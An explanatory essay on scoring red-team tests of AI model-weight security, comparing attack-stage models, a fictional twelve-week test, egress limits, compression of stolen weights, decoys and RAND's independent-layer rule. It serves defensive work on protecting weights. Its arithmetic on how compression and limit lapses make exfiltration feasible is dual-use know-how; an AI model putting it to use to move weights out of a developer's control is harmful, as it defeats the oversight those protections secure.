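# Scoring partial progress in red-team tests of model weight security

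## The stages of an attack on model weights

In a red-team test of model weight security, an AI developer authorises a group of people to try to steal one of its own models. The group works as a real thief would, and the developer uses the outcome to judge its defences. The group may finish with a complete copy of the model, or may never get into the network. It may also enter the network, obtain an employee's credentials or even open the model's files without taking a copy away. People who run and read such tests disagree about what these partial results mean, partly because they divide an attack into stages differently.

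### What a thief would take

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model produces useful output. The finished weights are stored in one very large file or a group of files. Training takes a great deal of expensive hardware, but running the finished model takes far less, and copying it takes only storage and a connection. Anyone who has a copy can use the model without paying to train it, and can run it without the developer's safeguards.

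Many of those safeguards depend on where the weights are stored. A developer that sells access to a model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sends customers only the answers, so it can filter requests, close an abusive account or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a copy on somebody else's hardware. A company can change leaked passwords, and a bank can cancel a stolen card, because the thief still needs the owner's system to accept them. A thief with the weights needs nothing more from the developer. Further copies cost almost nothing, so even if the police seized one, nobody could be sure that it was the last. The developer also can't rely on the refusals it trained into the model. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a security company's account of how routinely people now remove them from openly published models.

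METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' published safety policies in August 2024. According to its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, every policy included a commitment to protect the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. RAND, an American research organisation, similarly ranks weight security in levels, by the strength of the attacker that a developer could hold off. A red-team test is one of the few ways to check whether a developer has kept such a commitment before someone tries to steal the weights.

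### Who takes part, and the terms they use

A typical exercise involves three groups. The red team attacks. The defenders are the developer's ordinary security staff, who usually do not know that a test is under way, so they respond as they would to a real intruder. The control team, made up of the few insiders who do know, manages the risks of the exercise and decides what help the red team gets.

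*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the design paper for a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, defines the goal of red teaming as "accomplishing the end objective of an operation without being detected", in order to show the impact of a successful breach. It separates this from adversary emulation, in which testers imitate a particular known attacker and the organisation checks whether it can detect or stop that attacker at every applicable point. In practice people use "red team" for both, and I expect some of the disagreement over partial progress comes from this.

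Testing every point along an attack requires a record of each step, which a red team that aims at the end objective has little reason to keep. In that record, a stage is one step of an attack whose completion someone can observe and write down. A foothold is control of a first machine or account inside the target organisation. Exfiltration means moving data out of the organisation to a place the attacker controls, so reading the weights or copying them to another of the developer's machines does not count.

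A flag is a target that the parties agree on before the test, and capturing it proves that the red team reached a given point. It might be a harmless marker file in the same protected folder as the weights. A red team that retrieves the marker's contents has shown that it could have read the weights, without putting the real files at risk.

An assumed-breach test skips the break-in and gives the red team a foothold at the start, on the reasoning that a patient attacker will eventually get inside and that the interesting defences are further in. A control team can also grant access partway through a test, called a leg-up, when the red team cannot advance and the later stages would otherwise go untested.

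### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

The best-known list of stages comes from three employees of Lockheed Martin, the American defence company. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it from American military targeting doctrine, which describes an attack on a target as a chain of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Their version describes an intrusion into a computer network, and it has seven phases:

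1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder prepares the hostile file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target organisation.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs on a machine there.
5. Installation: the code leaves behind a lasting way in.
6. Command and control: the machine connects to the intruder, who can now work inside the network by hand.
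7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the intrusion was for, which is typically exfiltration.

Hutchins and colleagues argued that an intruder must complete each phase before starting the next, so a defender who blocks any one phase stops the whole attempt. They concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the common view that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

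Because the phases happen in order, defenders who detect an intruder in the fifth phase can assume that the first four have already succeeded. Scorers can therefore record an intruder's progress as a single number, the furthest phase reached. But this inference holds only if the intruder had no help. If a red team is given a foothold and reaches the weights, the test doesn't show whether the team could have broken in on its own.

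The paper by Hutchins and colleagues suggests that there is room for partial credit even though any single block breaks the chain and counts as a success for the defence. It describes an illustrative series of three attempts by one attacker over seven months. Defences stopped all three, so a pass-or-fail record would show three passes. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, but discovered in the process that the attacker had a new exploit they had no protection against. In March the attacker came back with the same exploit and a new means of delivery, and got past the defences that had worked in December. By June the defenders had protections at every phase from weaponisation to command and control. Hutchins and colleagues stress how much the three months differ, and use the differences to decide where the defender should spend money next.

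In a real case from March 2009, Lockheed Martin's incident team caught three attempts by one attacker, on the 3rd, 4th and 23rd. The last used a software flaw unknown to both the vendor and the defenders. The table of results marks the seventh phase "N/A" for all three attempts, but it has entries for installation and for command and control in every column, even though the team was by then blocking the attempts on delivery. Analysts filled in those entries by taking the blocked files apart and working out what would have happened next. A filled cell in such a table can therefore show what the attacker did or what the attacker would have done, and a score for a red-team test has to count only what the attacker did.

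A bigger problem with using the kill chain for weight theft is that six of its seven phases describe how an intruder gets in and takes control of a first machine. The seventh covers everything afterwards, including moving between machines, collecting data and removing it, which are the stages that matter most to a developer. A red team that has just begun to explore the network is therefore in the same phase as one that has left with the entire model.

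### MITRE ATT&CK

The other common vocabulary, ATT&CK, fills that gap but loses the order of the stages. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013 as a record of what real intruders do after they have entered a network. It grew out of a research programme in which one team imitated known attackers on a live part of MITRE's own network while another tried to detect them. Strom and colleagues describe the programme's approach as "assume breach". Its main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented behaviour, and it did not set out to measure whether the attackers could have got in.

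ATT&CK has two main levels, tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For instance, obtaining credentials is a tactic, and each known way to obtain them is a technique. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

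The ATT&CK tactics have no fixed order, unlike the phases of the kill chain. An intruder may look for credentials, move to another machine, and look for credentials again. MITRE notes that a single intrusion may not include every tactic, because an attacker's goals change along the way. It regards the two models as complementary, and ATT&CK as the more detailed.

This difference matters for scoring. In an ordered list, stage five is further than stage four, but using more tactics doesn't necessarily mean that a red team has got further. Suppose one team uses eleven of the fifteen tactics and never finds the weights, while another uses six and steals a copy. The first team has the higher count but the worse result, and the second may simply have worked more efficiently.

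The counts are also unstable. One technique can be tagged with several tactics, so a single action might score twice. MITRE also revises the catalogue. In April 2026 it split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into two (*Updates*, 2026), so a red team that did the same things in March and in May could have received different totals. ATT&CK was never a scoring system, so these are not defects in it. Strom and colleagues warn that it is not a checklist and that full coverage of its techniques is unrealistic.

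A test of weight security needs its own list of stages, which can take the idea of an order from the kill chain and much of its vocabulary from ATT&CK. The order will always be partly an assumption. Parts of it are close to logically necessary, since nobody can take a copy of a file without some way to read it, but other parts depend on the attacker. For example, an employee who decides to steal the weights already has credentials and perhaps access to the weights, and so starts in the middle of the list.

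### A twelve-week test

The example throughout is a fictional developer whose model has 2 terabytes of weights (a trillion numbers at two bytes each). Two independent security layers protect the weights, and each should keep them safe even if every other defence has failed. The first is access control, which lets only a few accounts read the files. The second is an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the protected system in a given time. The developer has set this limit at 5% of the size of the weights per year.

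The developer hires a red team for 12 weeks and agrees with it on seven stages. The fourth stage involves the research cluster, the group of machines on which staff train and study models. The sixth involves staging a copy of the weights, which means gathering it in one place inside the network, ready for removal.

| Stage | Kill chain phase | Nearest ATT&CK tactic | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
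| 1. Reconnaissance | 1 | Reconnaissance | Completed unaided |
| 2. Foothold | 2 to 6 | Initial Access | Not achieved; the control team granted it |
| 3. Employee credentials | 7 | Credential Access | Completed unaided |
| 4. Research cluster | 7 | Lateral Movement | Completed unaided |
| 5. Read access to the weights | 7 | Collection | Completed unaided |
| 6. A copy staged inside | 7 | Collection | Completed unaided |
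| 7. A copy outside | 7 | Exfiltration | Begun; 0.19% moved out |

The red team completes its reconnaissance but cannot get a foothold, so the control team gives it one. Without further help, the red team obtains an employee's credentials, reaches the research cluster, gains read access to the weights and stages a full copy. It spends the remaining two weeks moving data out as fast as the egress limit permits.

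A limit of 5% of 2,000 gigabytes a year allows 100 gigabytes a year, or about 1.9 gigabytes a week. In two weeks the red team gets out about 3.8 gigabytes, which is 0.19% of the weights. A complete copy would take 20 years. Even if the red team had started on the first day of the test, it would have finished with about 23 gigabytes, a little over 1%. So as long as the limit held, no red team could have completed the seventh stage in the time available, however skilled it was.

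People can agree on the facts of this test and still disagree about whether the developer failed. Nobody stole the model, but the red team defeated one of two layers of defense, each of which the developer had built to be sufficient alone. The team completed five of the seven stages unaided, though it never broke in. A small fraction of the weights also got out.

### Why the question is pressing

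As long as such tests are voluntary and private, a developer can answer that question for itself, or leave it open and just fix what the red team found. A legal duty to test would make this harder, because a regulator or auditor would also have to read the result.

Proposals for such a duty now come from the industry itself. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which he calls "an early outline" for American legislation on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It is based on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development. The timing gives the outline some chance of being considered. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles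 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported the same day that Democratic leaders have called for a law on AI and that their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January.

Anthropic set out its position on weight security in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of a longer framework. It describes model weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. It recommends that frontier developers protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, share the details with a designated government agency on request, and "test their own defenses regularly". The proposed rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, and only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Civil penalties would rise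 with repeated violations.

The recommendation gives no criterion for passing or failing a security test. An agency that asked the fictional developer for its record would learn that the developer had tested its defences, as recommended, but would still have to decide how to interpret the five completed stages and the 3.8 gigabytes.

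## The view that only a completed theft counts as failure

On the simplest reading of the twelve-week test, the developer passed because the red team tried to steal a model and did not succeed. People who take this view accept that the team found weaknesses, and would want the developer to fix them. But they reserve the word "failure" for a thief leaving with a usable copy of the weights, because that is what all the defences exist to prevent.

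The best argument for this view is that if a foothold counts as a failure, the result mostly measures the size of the company. Suppose an intruder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over any given laptop in a year. A developer with 2,000 laptops then has an 86% chance of having at least one taken over, while a developer with 200 equally secure laptops has an 18% chance.

Companies that run red-team tests tend to agree that some break-ins are inevitable. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) calls it unrealistic to prevent all initial access, and quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, as saying, "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in". Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, applied the same reasoning when it revised one client's test plan. It proposed to assume that the first break-in would succeed, and moved the target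 from the chief executive's email to the research information that state-backed intruders were more likely to want.

Developers build several defences in a row because they expect to lose some of them. The outer ones slow an intruder down and give the security staff a chance to notice. If one of them falls and the weights stay safe, the design has worked. A developer whose score drops with every compromised laptop also has a reason to spend its money on laptops, when the same money might do more good close to the weights. (RAND's rule for independent security layers, under which the loss of one is a failure, conflicts with this reasoning.)

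The view also separates weight theft from other security failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used it to access models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. The access stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights or breached the company's core networks. Anyone who scores weight security by theft alone would record no failure here and treat the misuse as a separate problem.

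### One objective per test

Tests of this kind usually follow a method called objective-based red teaming. The client and the red team agree beforehand on an outcome that would seriously damage the organisation. The red team chooses its own route to that outcome, then reports whether it succeeded and how.

SpecterOps' *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026) argues for a single primary objective in each engagement. When a client brings two or three, the red team has to decide during the test which one to pursue, and the client ends up with partial answers to several questions. The team can take up secondary objectives once it has settled the primary one.

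SpecterOps also advises clients to define an objective by its impact and leave the method open. Its example of a weak objective is to obtain domain administrator credentials, which give control over most of a company's accounts and machines. An attacker may be able to reach confidential data without them, and a red team required to collect them may never try other routes. Its stronger version is to test whether an attacker with access to an ordinary workstation could reach confidential customer data. By the same logic, the credentials and the research cluster in the twelve-week test were only parts of a route, and a team that found a shorter route should not score lower.

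This supports having one objective, but it doesn't show which one to choose. If the objective had been to *reach* the weights, the red team would have met it at stage five, when it gained read access. Another of SpecterOps' examples, exfiltrating a product's source code, does require taking something out. SpecterOps sells these tests, and it supports its advice with anecdotes from its own work and no figures. It also wants a test to show more than whether the team met the objective. Its reports include a timeline of the attack, and it regards detection and response as the main things to learn about.

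There is a better reason to choose theft as the objective when the target is a set of weights. An intruder who reads a patient's medical record has already done the harm, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and use them later. The thief needs the file, and probably most of it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) model an attack and assume that part of the weights is worth far less to a thief than the whole set.

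### Limits on outgoing data

Because the file is so large, a limit on outgoing data can also protect the weights from an intruder who has beaten every other defence. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in February 2024 that such a limit might keep the weights safe even if an attacker totally compromised the servers that run the model.

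Developers have begun to use the idea. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. It expected eventually to make the limits low enough that stealing the weights without being noticed first would be very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". If a developer achieves that, losses early in an attack matter much less.

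RAND's (2024) report on protecting model weights defines five security levels. The fourth should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hackers. At that level, RAND recommends using hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to keep the protected system's total output across all continuous connections below a fraction of the weights' size per year. It gives 5% as an example but says the right figure needs more research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since written a standard for the fifth level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

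The fictional developer uses this limit. Under it, a full copy would take 20 years, and a red team could remove about 1.2% of the weights in twelve weeks. Both figures depend only on the percentage, so they are the same for a model of any size.

A thief may not need the file at its full size. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would keep only 4 bits of each weight, since models still work reasonably well at that precision. It also advises them to assume that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, and recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Brown and colleagues report that a thief who is willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100. Their clearest result, a factor of 16, comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights, but they also found signs that larger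 models are easier to shrink.

Brown and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that a theft goes unnoticed. If defenders have a fixed probability *p* of detecting it each day, and the theft takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies this formula, with an assumed *p* of 1%, to the fictional developer, whose limit is 100 gigabytes a year.

| What the thief needs | Size | Time at the limit | Share removable in 12 weeks | Chance of going unnoticed |
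| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full file | 2,000 GB | 20 years | 1.2% | Practically zero |
| 4 bits of each weight | 500 GB | 5 years | 4.6% | Practically zero |
| A tenth of the full size | 200 GB | 2 years | 12% | 0.07% |
| A quarter of a 4-bit copy, or a file shrunk 16 times | 125 GB | 15 months | 18% | 1% |
| A file shrunk 100 times | 20 GB | 73 days | All of it | 48% |

The protection depends heavily on the size of the smallest version of the weights that would still be worth stealing. At full size, the limit makes theft hopeless. If 100-fold compression works on a model this large, a thief needs about ten weeks and has a roughly even chance of succeeding.

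A developer could respond by lowering the limit, but the limit also applies to customers' answers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 11 megabytes a year. At that rate, the fictional developer's entire allowance would be enough for about 9,000 customers. Rinberg and colleagues compressed text written by models to about a tenth of its size. That would raise the number to perhaps 90,000, which is still very few for a popular product.

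This is probably why the experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Redwood Research's post gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to get past the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence but offer no strong guarantee. These were guesses by one researcher, who said he was not a security expert.

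The limit does not protect small secrets. RAND points out in a separate report that algorithmic insights, the ideas developers use to build better models, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A rule based on completed theft of the weights does not count these leaks.

### What to count if nobody can take a full copy

If only the theft of a full-size copy counts as failure, a developer with the egress limit in place would pass a twelve-week test even if it had no other defences. People who hold this view therefore need a criterion that a red team could meet in the time available.

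They could set a threshold and count 20 gigabytes outside the network as a theft. This is easy to check, but if the rate of outbound data is limited, the amount a red team can remove depends on when it reaches the weights. A team that arrived on the first day could remove 23 gigabytes, while one that arrived in the eleventh week could remove only 3.8. The result would then depend partly on the speed of the earlier stages, which isn't supposed to count under this view.

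A threshold based on the rate of transfer avoids that problem. If a red team moves 50 gigabytes in an hour, a full copy of the fictional model would take 40 hours, and the test can stop without waiting for the rest. The parties could agree that the developer fails if a copy of the effective size would take less than a year, but they would have to agree on the effective size first. At the fictional developer's limit, the developer would pass if the effective size were 200 gigabytes, which would take two years to copy, but fail if it were 20 gigabytes, which would take 73 days.

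The red team could also show that it can bypass the limit by sending a small marked file out through a route that the limit doesn't cover. That would show that the 20-year figure is wrong, but the route would also have to be fast enough to matter. At 100 bits a second, moving 2 terabytes would take about 5,000 years. The most sensible version of the rule is probably that the developer fails if the red team demonstrates any route, within the limit or around it, that could carry an effective copy out in an agreed time.

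### Stand-ins for the real weights

A red team can demonstrate all of this without accessing the model's weights. Removing real weights would be reckless, because their safety would then depend on the red team's own security.

The control team can create a dummy file of random numbers and store it in the same place as the weights. The dummy needs the same permissions and monitoring as the weights, or the test will reveal little about their security. A red team that gets the dummy out has done what a thief would have to do. The dummy should match the compressed size of the weights, because random numbers don't compress and a full-size dummy would make theft look harder than it is.

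A marked decoy is a fake model that contains a hidden identifier, so the control team can confirm that a file found outside the protected system came from it. For everyday defence, RAND similarly recommends putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alarm that sounds if anyone opens it. RAND notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective. A test will be less informative if the red team recognises the decoy as fake. Brown and colleagues suggest marking the real weights too, so that a developer can trace a stolen copy, and found this cheap and effective.

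The third option is a measured transfer. The red team sends out an agreed amount of harmless data, and the control team times it and works out how long a full copy would take. A short transfer may end before the defenders can react. At 50 gigabytes an hour, a 2-terabyte file would take 40 hours to copy, but the thief would get only a quarter of it if the security staff cut the connection after ten hours. The transfer should therefore run long enough to test the response. SpecterOps describes an objective of this kind, in which the red team exfiltrates a large volume of data from a sensitive system to see whether the defenders can detect and stop it.

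RAND's fourth security level would include regular attempts of this kind, both automated and manual. In the automated attempts, software inside the protected system continually tries to copy itself and contact an internet address, to check that the system is still isolated. In the manual attempts, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out. Both begin where stage five of the twelve-week test ended, so they test the final stage no matter how hard the earlier stages are.

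American government standards already contain a version of this requirement. myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* reproduces a control from NIST, the American standards agency, that requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to conduct exfiltration tests. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* lists the same control under FedRAMP High, the strictest American security rules for unclassified government cloud services. RAND also includes FedRAMP High at its fourth level. But each organisation can choose how often to test, so one test a year could satisfy the control.

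### The attacker's extra time

A foreign intelligence service can work on the same target for years, but few developers would pay a red team for that long. A red team that failed to steal the weights in twelve weeks might well have succeeded with three years.

Supporters of the view reply that this is a reason to improve the test rather than to count an incomplete theft as a theft. The developer can extend the test or give the red team resources that make up for the missing time. RAND already calls for an elite outside team at its third level, with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials. A red team that can read the code doesn't have to spend months working out how the system works.

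That reply works well for attacks that need skill or knowledge, but less well for attacks that need patience. Suppose a misconfiguration disables the egress limit for a few days once every two years on average. A twelve-week test has about an 11% chance of including such a lapse, compared with 78% for an intruder who waits quietly inside for three years. Giving the red team more money or better engineers would not change its odds.

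Automated exfiltration attempts work better here because they run all year and could catch the lapse within hours. Someone who judges security by completed theft therefore has good reason to want them alongside the red team. But nobody can run a test for 20 years, so confidence that the limit would hold for that long has to come from the hardware design and the arithmetic.

### The verdict on the twelve-week test

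On this view the fictional developer passed. No usable copy left the network, and the egress limit, which was meant to prevent such a theft, held the red team to 3.8 gigabytes. That is 0.19% of the full file, and RAND doubts that even 1% of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, though it warns that this may change. The stages that the red team completed become a list of repairs, with the failure of access control at the top. However, if a thief could shrink the weights 100 times, 3.8 gigabytes would be 19% of what was needed, and a red team that had reached the files on the first day could have taken the whole compressed copy. The red team also never tried to get around the limit and spent its last two weeks sending data at the permitted rate. A careful supporter of this view would pass the developer, tell it to recalculate the limit for a much smaller file, and ask for a second test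 in which the red team starts with access to the weights and tries to get a dummy copy out.

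## The view that the defeat of one protective layer counts as failure

The developer that passed under the theft-only view fails under this one. In the twelve-week test, the red team got past access control, one of two independent security layers around the weights. RAND recommends treating the loss of any such layer as "a failure of the system's security", even if the other layers hold and nobody copies the weights.

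People who hold this view reason that the second layer of weight security exists in case the first one fails, so a developer whose first layer has failed no longer has the protection it planned for. Similarly, an airliner that loses one of its two engines can usually land safely, but the airline repairs the engine before the next flight.

### RAND's rule

The rule appears briefly among the measures for the third of RAND's five security levels. The developer's security team maintains two layers and has to believe that each would stay secure even if an attacker completely undermined the other. Reviewers, including red teams, then test each layer separately. The fourth and fifth levels require more layers.

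| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Independent layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | No number given |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | No number given |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state hackers, in their standard operations | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 8 |

RAND asks for several layers because attackers sometimes hold zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. No fix is available for such a flaw, so an attacker with the right one may defeat even a well-built layer. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic. People reported 21 high-severity flaws in it over nine years, or about one every five months. RAND expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any time.

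The number of layers rises with the attacker's supply of zero-days. RAND assumes attackers have one occasionally at the third level, have many at the fourth, and can produce them "at a high pace" at the fifth. It doesn't explain how it arrived at two, four and eight layers. RAND consulted experts repeatedly while developing the levels, and they mostly agreed about the first two but not about the last two. Some thought the measures at level three would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

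### How much protection a layer adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, an attacker's probability of getting past all of them is the product of the probabilities of getting past each one.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating any one layer. With two layers, the chance of losing the weights is 1%. If the attacker has already defeated one of them, the chance rises to 10%, ten times the risk the developer planned for. This increase is the main argument for calling the result a failure, even though nobody has stolen anything.

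The calculation is accurate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of some event that defeats every layer at once. With *n* layers, the total risk is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1^*n*.

| Layers | All fall, if independent | All fall, after one has already gone | All fall, with a 2% common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
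| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

The third column assumes that the layers fail independently. When a common cause can defeat them all, going from two layers to four reduces the risk by only a third, and going from four to eight reduces it hardly at all. Halving the chance of the common cause would help much more, cutting the risk with four layers from 2.0% to 1.0%.

A common cause also means that when one layer falls, the other is more likely to have fallen too. Under these assumptions, any one layer has an 11.8% chance of falling, and both have a 2.98% chance of falling together. So if a developer finds that one of its two layers has fallen and doesn't know why, the chance that the other has also fallen is 2.98 divided by 11.8, or about 25%. If the layers were independent, it would be 10%. The developer therefore has good reason to treat the loss as serious until it finds the cause.

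A single weakness can let an attacker past two layers at once. One administrator account may control both the list of accounts that can read the weights and the egress limit, so an attacker who steals it could remove both protections. Two layers may rely on the same encryption software. A researcher may also have left a copy of the weights on a server that neither layer covers. RAND uses this last example to explain why a developer with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its weights.

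None of these percentages comes from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so nobody can estimate a layer's failure rate from past thefts. The percentages illustrate how the risks relate to each other, but not how large they are.

### Layers and stages

A layer is a defence that the developer expects to be enough by itself. Confusing it with a stage, which is a step the attacker takes, makes this rule sound much harsher than it is.

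A compromised laptop therefore counts as a failure under the rule only if the developer had declared the laptop's security to be a layer, which no sensible developer would do. So the rule doesn't penalise large companies for having more laptops. RAND makes a similar judgement when it estimates how likely various attacks are to succeed. It counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs further steps to steal them, but not if it only gives control of a random company device with no useful permissions.

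In the twelve-week test, the red team obtained credentials and reached the research cluster without defeating either layer. It defeated access control at the fifth stage, when it gained read access to the weights. Staging a copy at the sixth stage defeated no further layer, because the developer had not declared one meant to prevent it. The four stages completed after the foothold therefore count as one lost layer. With the administrator's account described above, a red team could instead defeat both layers in a single stage.

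### Why the developer has to declare its layers first

If nobody writes down the layers before the test, both sides can choose them afterwards. A developer whose access control was defeated can say that it was only ever a precaution and that the egress limit was the real protection. A critic can count any control the red team got past as a layer. Experts might not settle the argument, since the ones RAND interviewed agreed more about which measures a developer should have than about which of them provide the most protection.

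A useful declaration specifies what counts as defeating each layer. The fictional developer's access control could count as defeated if an account not on the approved list reads a marker file stored with the weights. The egress limit could count as defeated if the red team finds any route that carries data out faster than 100 gigabytes a year. Sending data at the permitted rate would not count, because the limit is meant to allow that.

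The declaration should also list what each layer depends on, including the people who can change it, the software it runs and the company that supplied it. If the same name appears under two layers, the developer has found a possible common cause of failure before the test begins, and can either remove the shared dependency or declare the two as a single layer.

Declaring the layers also changes the test. A red team that starts from outside meets the layers in order, so if the first stops it, the second goes untested. To test each layer separately, the control team has to give the red team whatever it would have if the other layers had failed. For the egress limit, that means starting with full access to the weights. RAND's third level accordingly lets testers request any access that would help them test another part of the system.

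A written list of layers and their dependencies would be very useful to a thief. For its fourth security level, RAND tells developers to treat the details of their weight security system as sensitive. So the developer should probably give the declaration to the control team and an outside reviewer in confidence, and publish at most the number of layers and the result for each.

### The SL5 Standard

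Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn RAND's fifth level into a formal standard. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose participants include security engineers from the leading AI developers. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices do not reach the fifth level, and developers will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. The group wants developers to be able to move to that level within months of deciding to.

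Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. To withstand such an attacker, a developer would build a network with no connection to the outside world and keep the weights there in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave would occupy a single facility and have no direct network link to any other enclave.

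The main protection against exfiltration is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to prevent theft even if other security measures fail and nobody notices the attempt, which is very close to RAND's definition of an independent layer. They don't set a figure for the limit, and list it among their open questions. (At its fifth level, RAND allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave a completely isolated network.) They also note that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need to get out of the enclave.

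Another requirement deals directly with common causes. Network traffic between facilities must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product would leave the other device working. This follows the "Rule of Two", a practice of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

The draft's testing provisions include the same NIST control on exfiltration as FedRAMP High, again with no set frequency. Developers would also check a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, confirming, for example, that a chip rejects unsigned code and keeps its memory hidden from its host computer. These checks resemble RAND's separate tests of each layer, but they are done on components, before the system is in use.

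The draft keeps RAND's idea of a defence that works when the others have failed, but it does not require eight layers or any other number. It also doesn't require red-team exercises or include RAND's rule that the failure of one defence is a failure of the whole. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and the full standard will build on existing government requirements, so these omissions should not be read as a rejection. For now, a reviewer who wanted to fail a developer for losing one layer would have to cite RAND's 2024 report.

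### Whether anyone could pass

The most obvious objection is that nearly every serious test would end in failure. If each layer has a 10% chance of being defeated, the chance that at least one is defeated is 19% with two layers, 34% with four and 57% with eight, even though the added layers make the weights much safer.

The problem is worse against stronger attackers, who are more likely to defeat any given layer. Suppose a developer at each level wants to keep the chance that attackers defeat every layer at 1%, and the red team is as capable as the attackers at that level. The table shows how weak each layer could be and how often the developer would fail the test.

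| Layers | Chance that each one falls | Chance that all fall | Chance that at least one falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 4 | 32% | 1% | 78% |
| 8 | 56% | 1% | 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a developer with eight layers would be as safe as it intended but would still fail 999 out of 1,000 tests. A supporter of the rule could reply that a defence that attackers break more than half the time isn't a layer in RAND's sense, because nobody could believe it would stay secure. That is true, but it exposes a tension in RAND's position. RAND treats each break as a failure, even though it asks for eight layers because it expects the strongest attackers to keep breaking them.

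A better reply is that "failure" here means the developer has to repair something. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, has since proposed a programme that would work this way in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. Developers would have to fix critical findings quickly, but Nevo doesn't propose a pass mark.

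The risk to the weights after one layer falls depends heavily on how quickly the developer repairs it. If each layer has a 10% chance of falling in a given year, a developer that relies on its last layer for the whole year has a 10% chance of losing the weights. A developer that repairs the broken layer in two weeks has only about a 0.4% chance of losing them in that time. Both developers lost a layer in the test, so a reviewer who recorded only "failure" for each would miss most of this difference.

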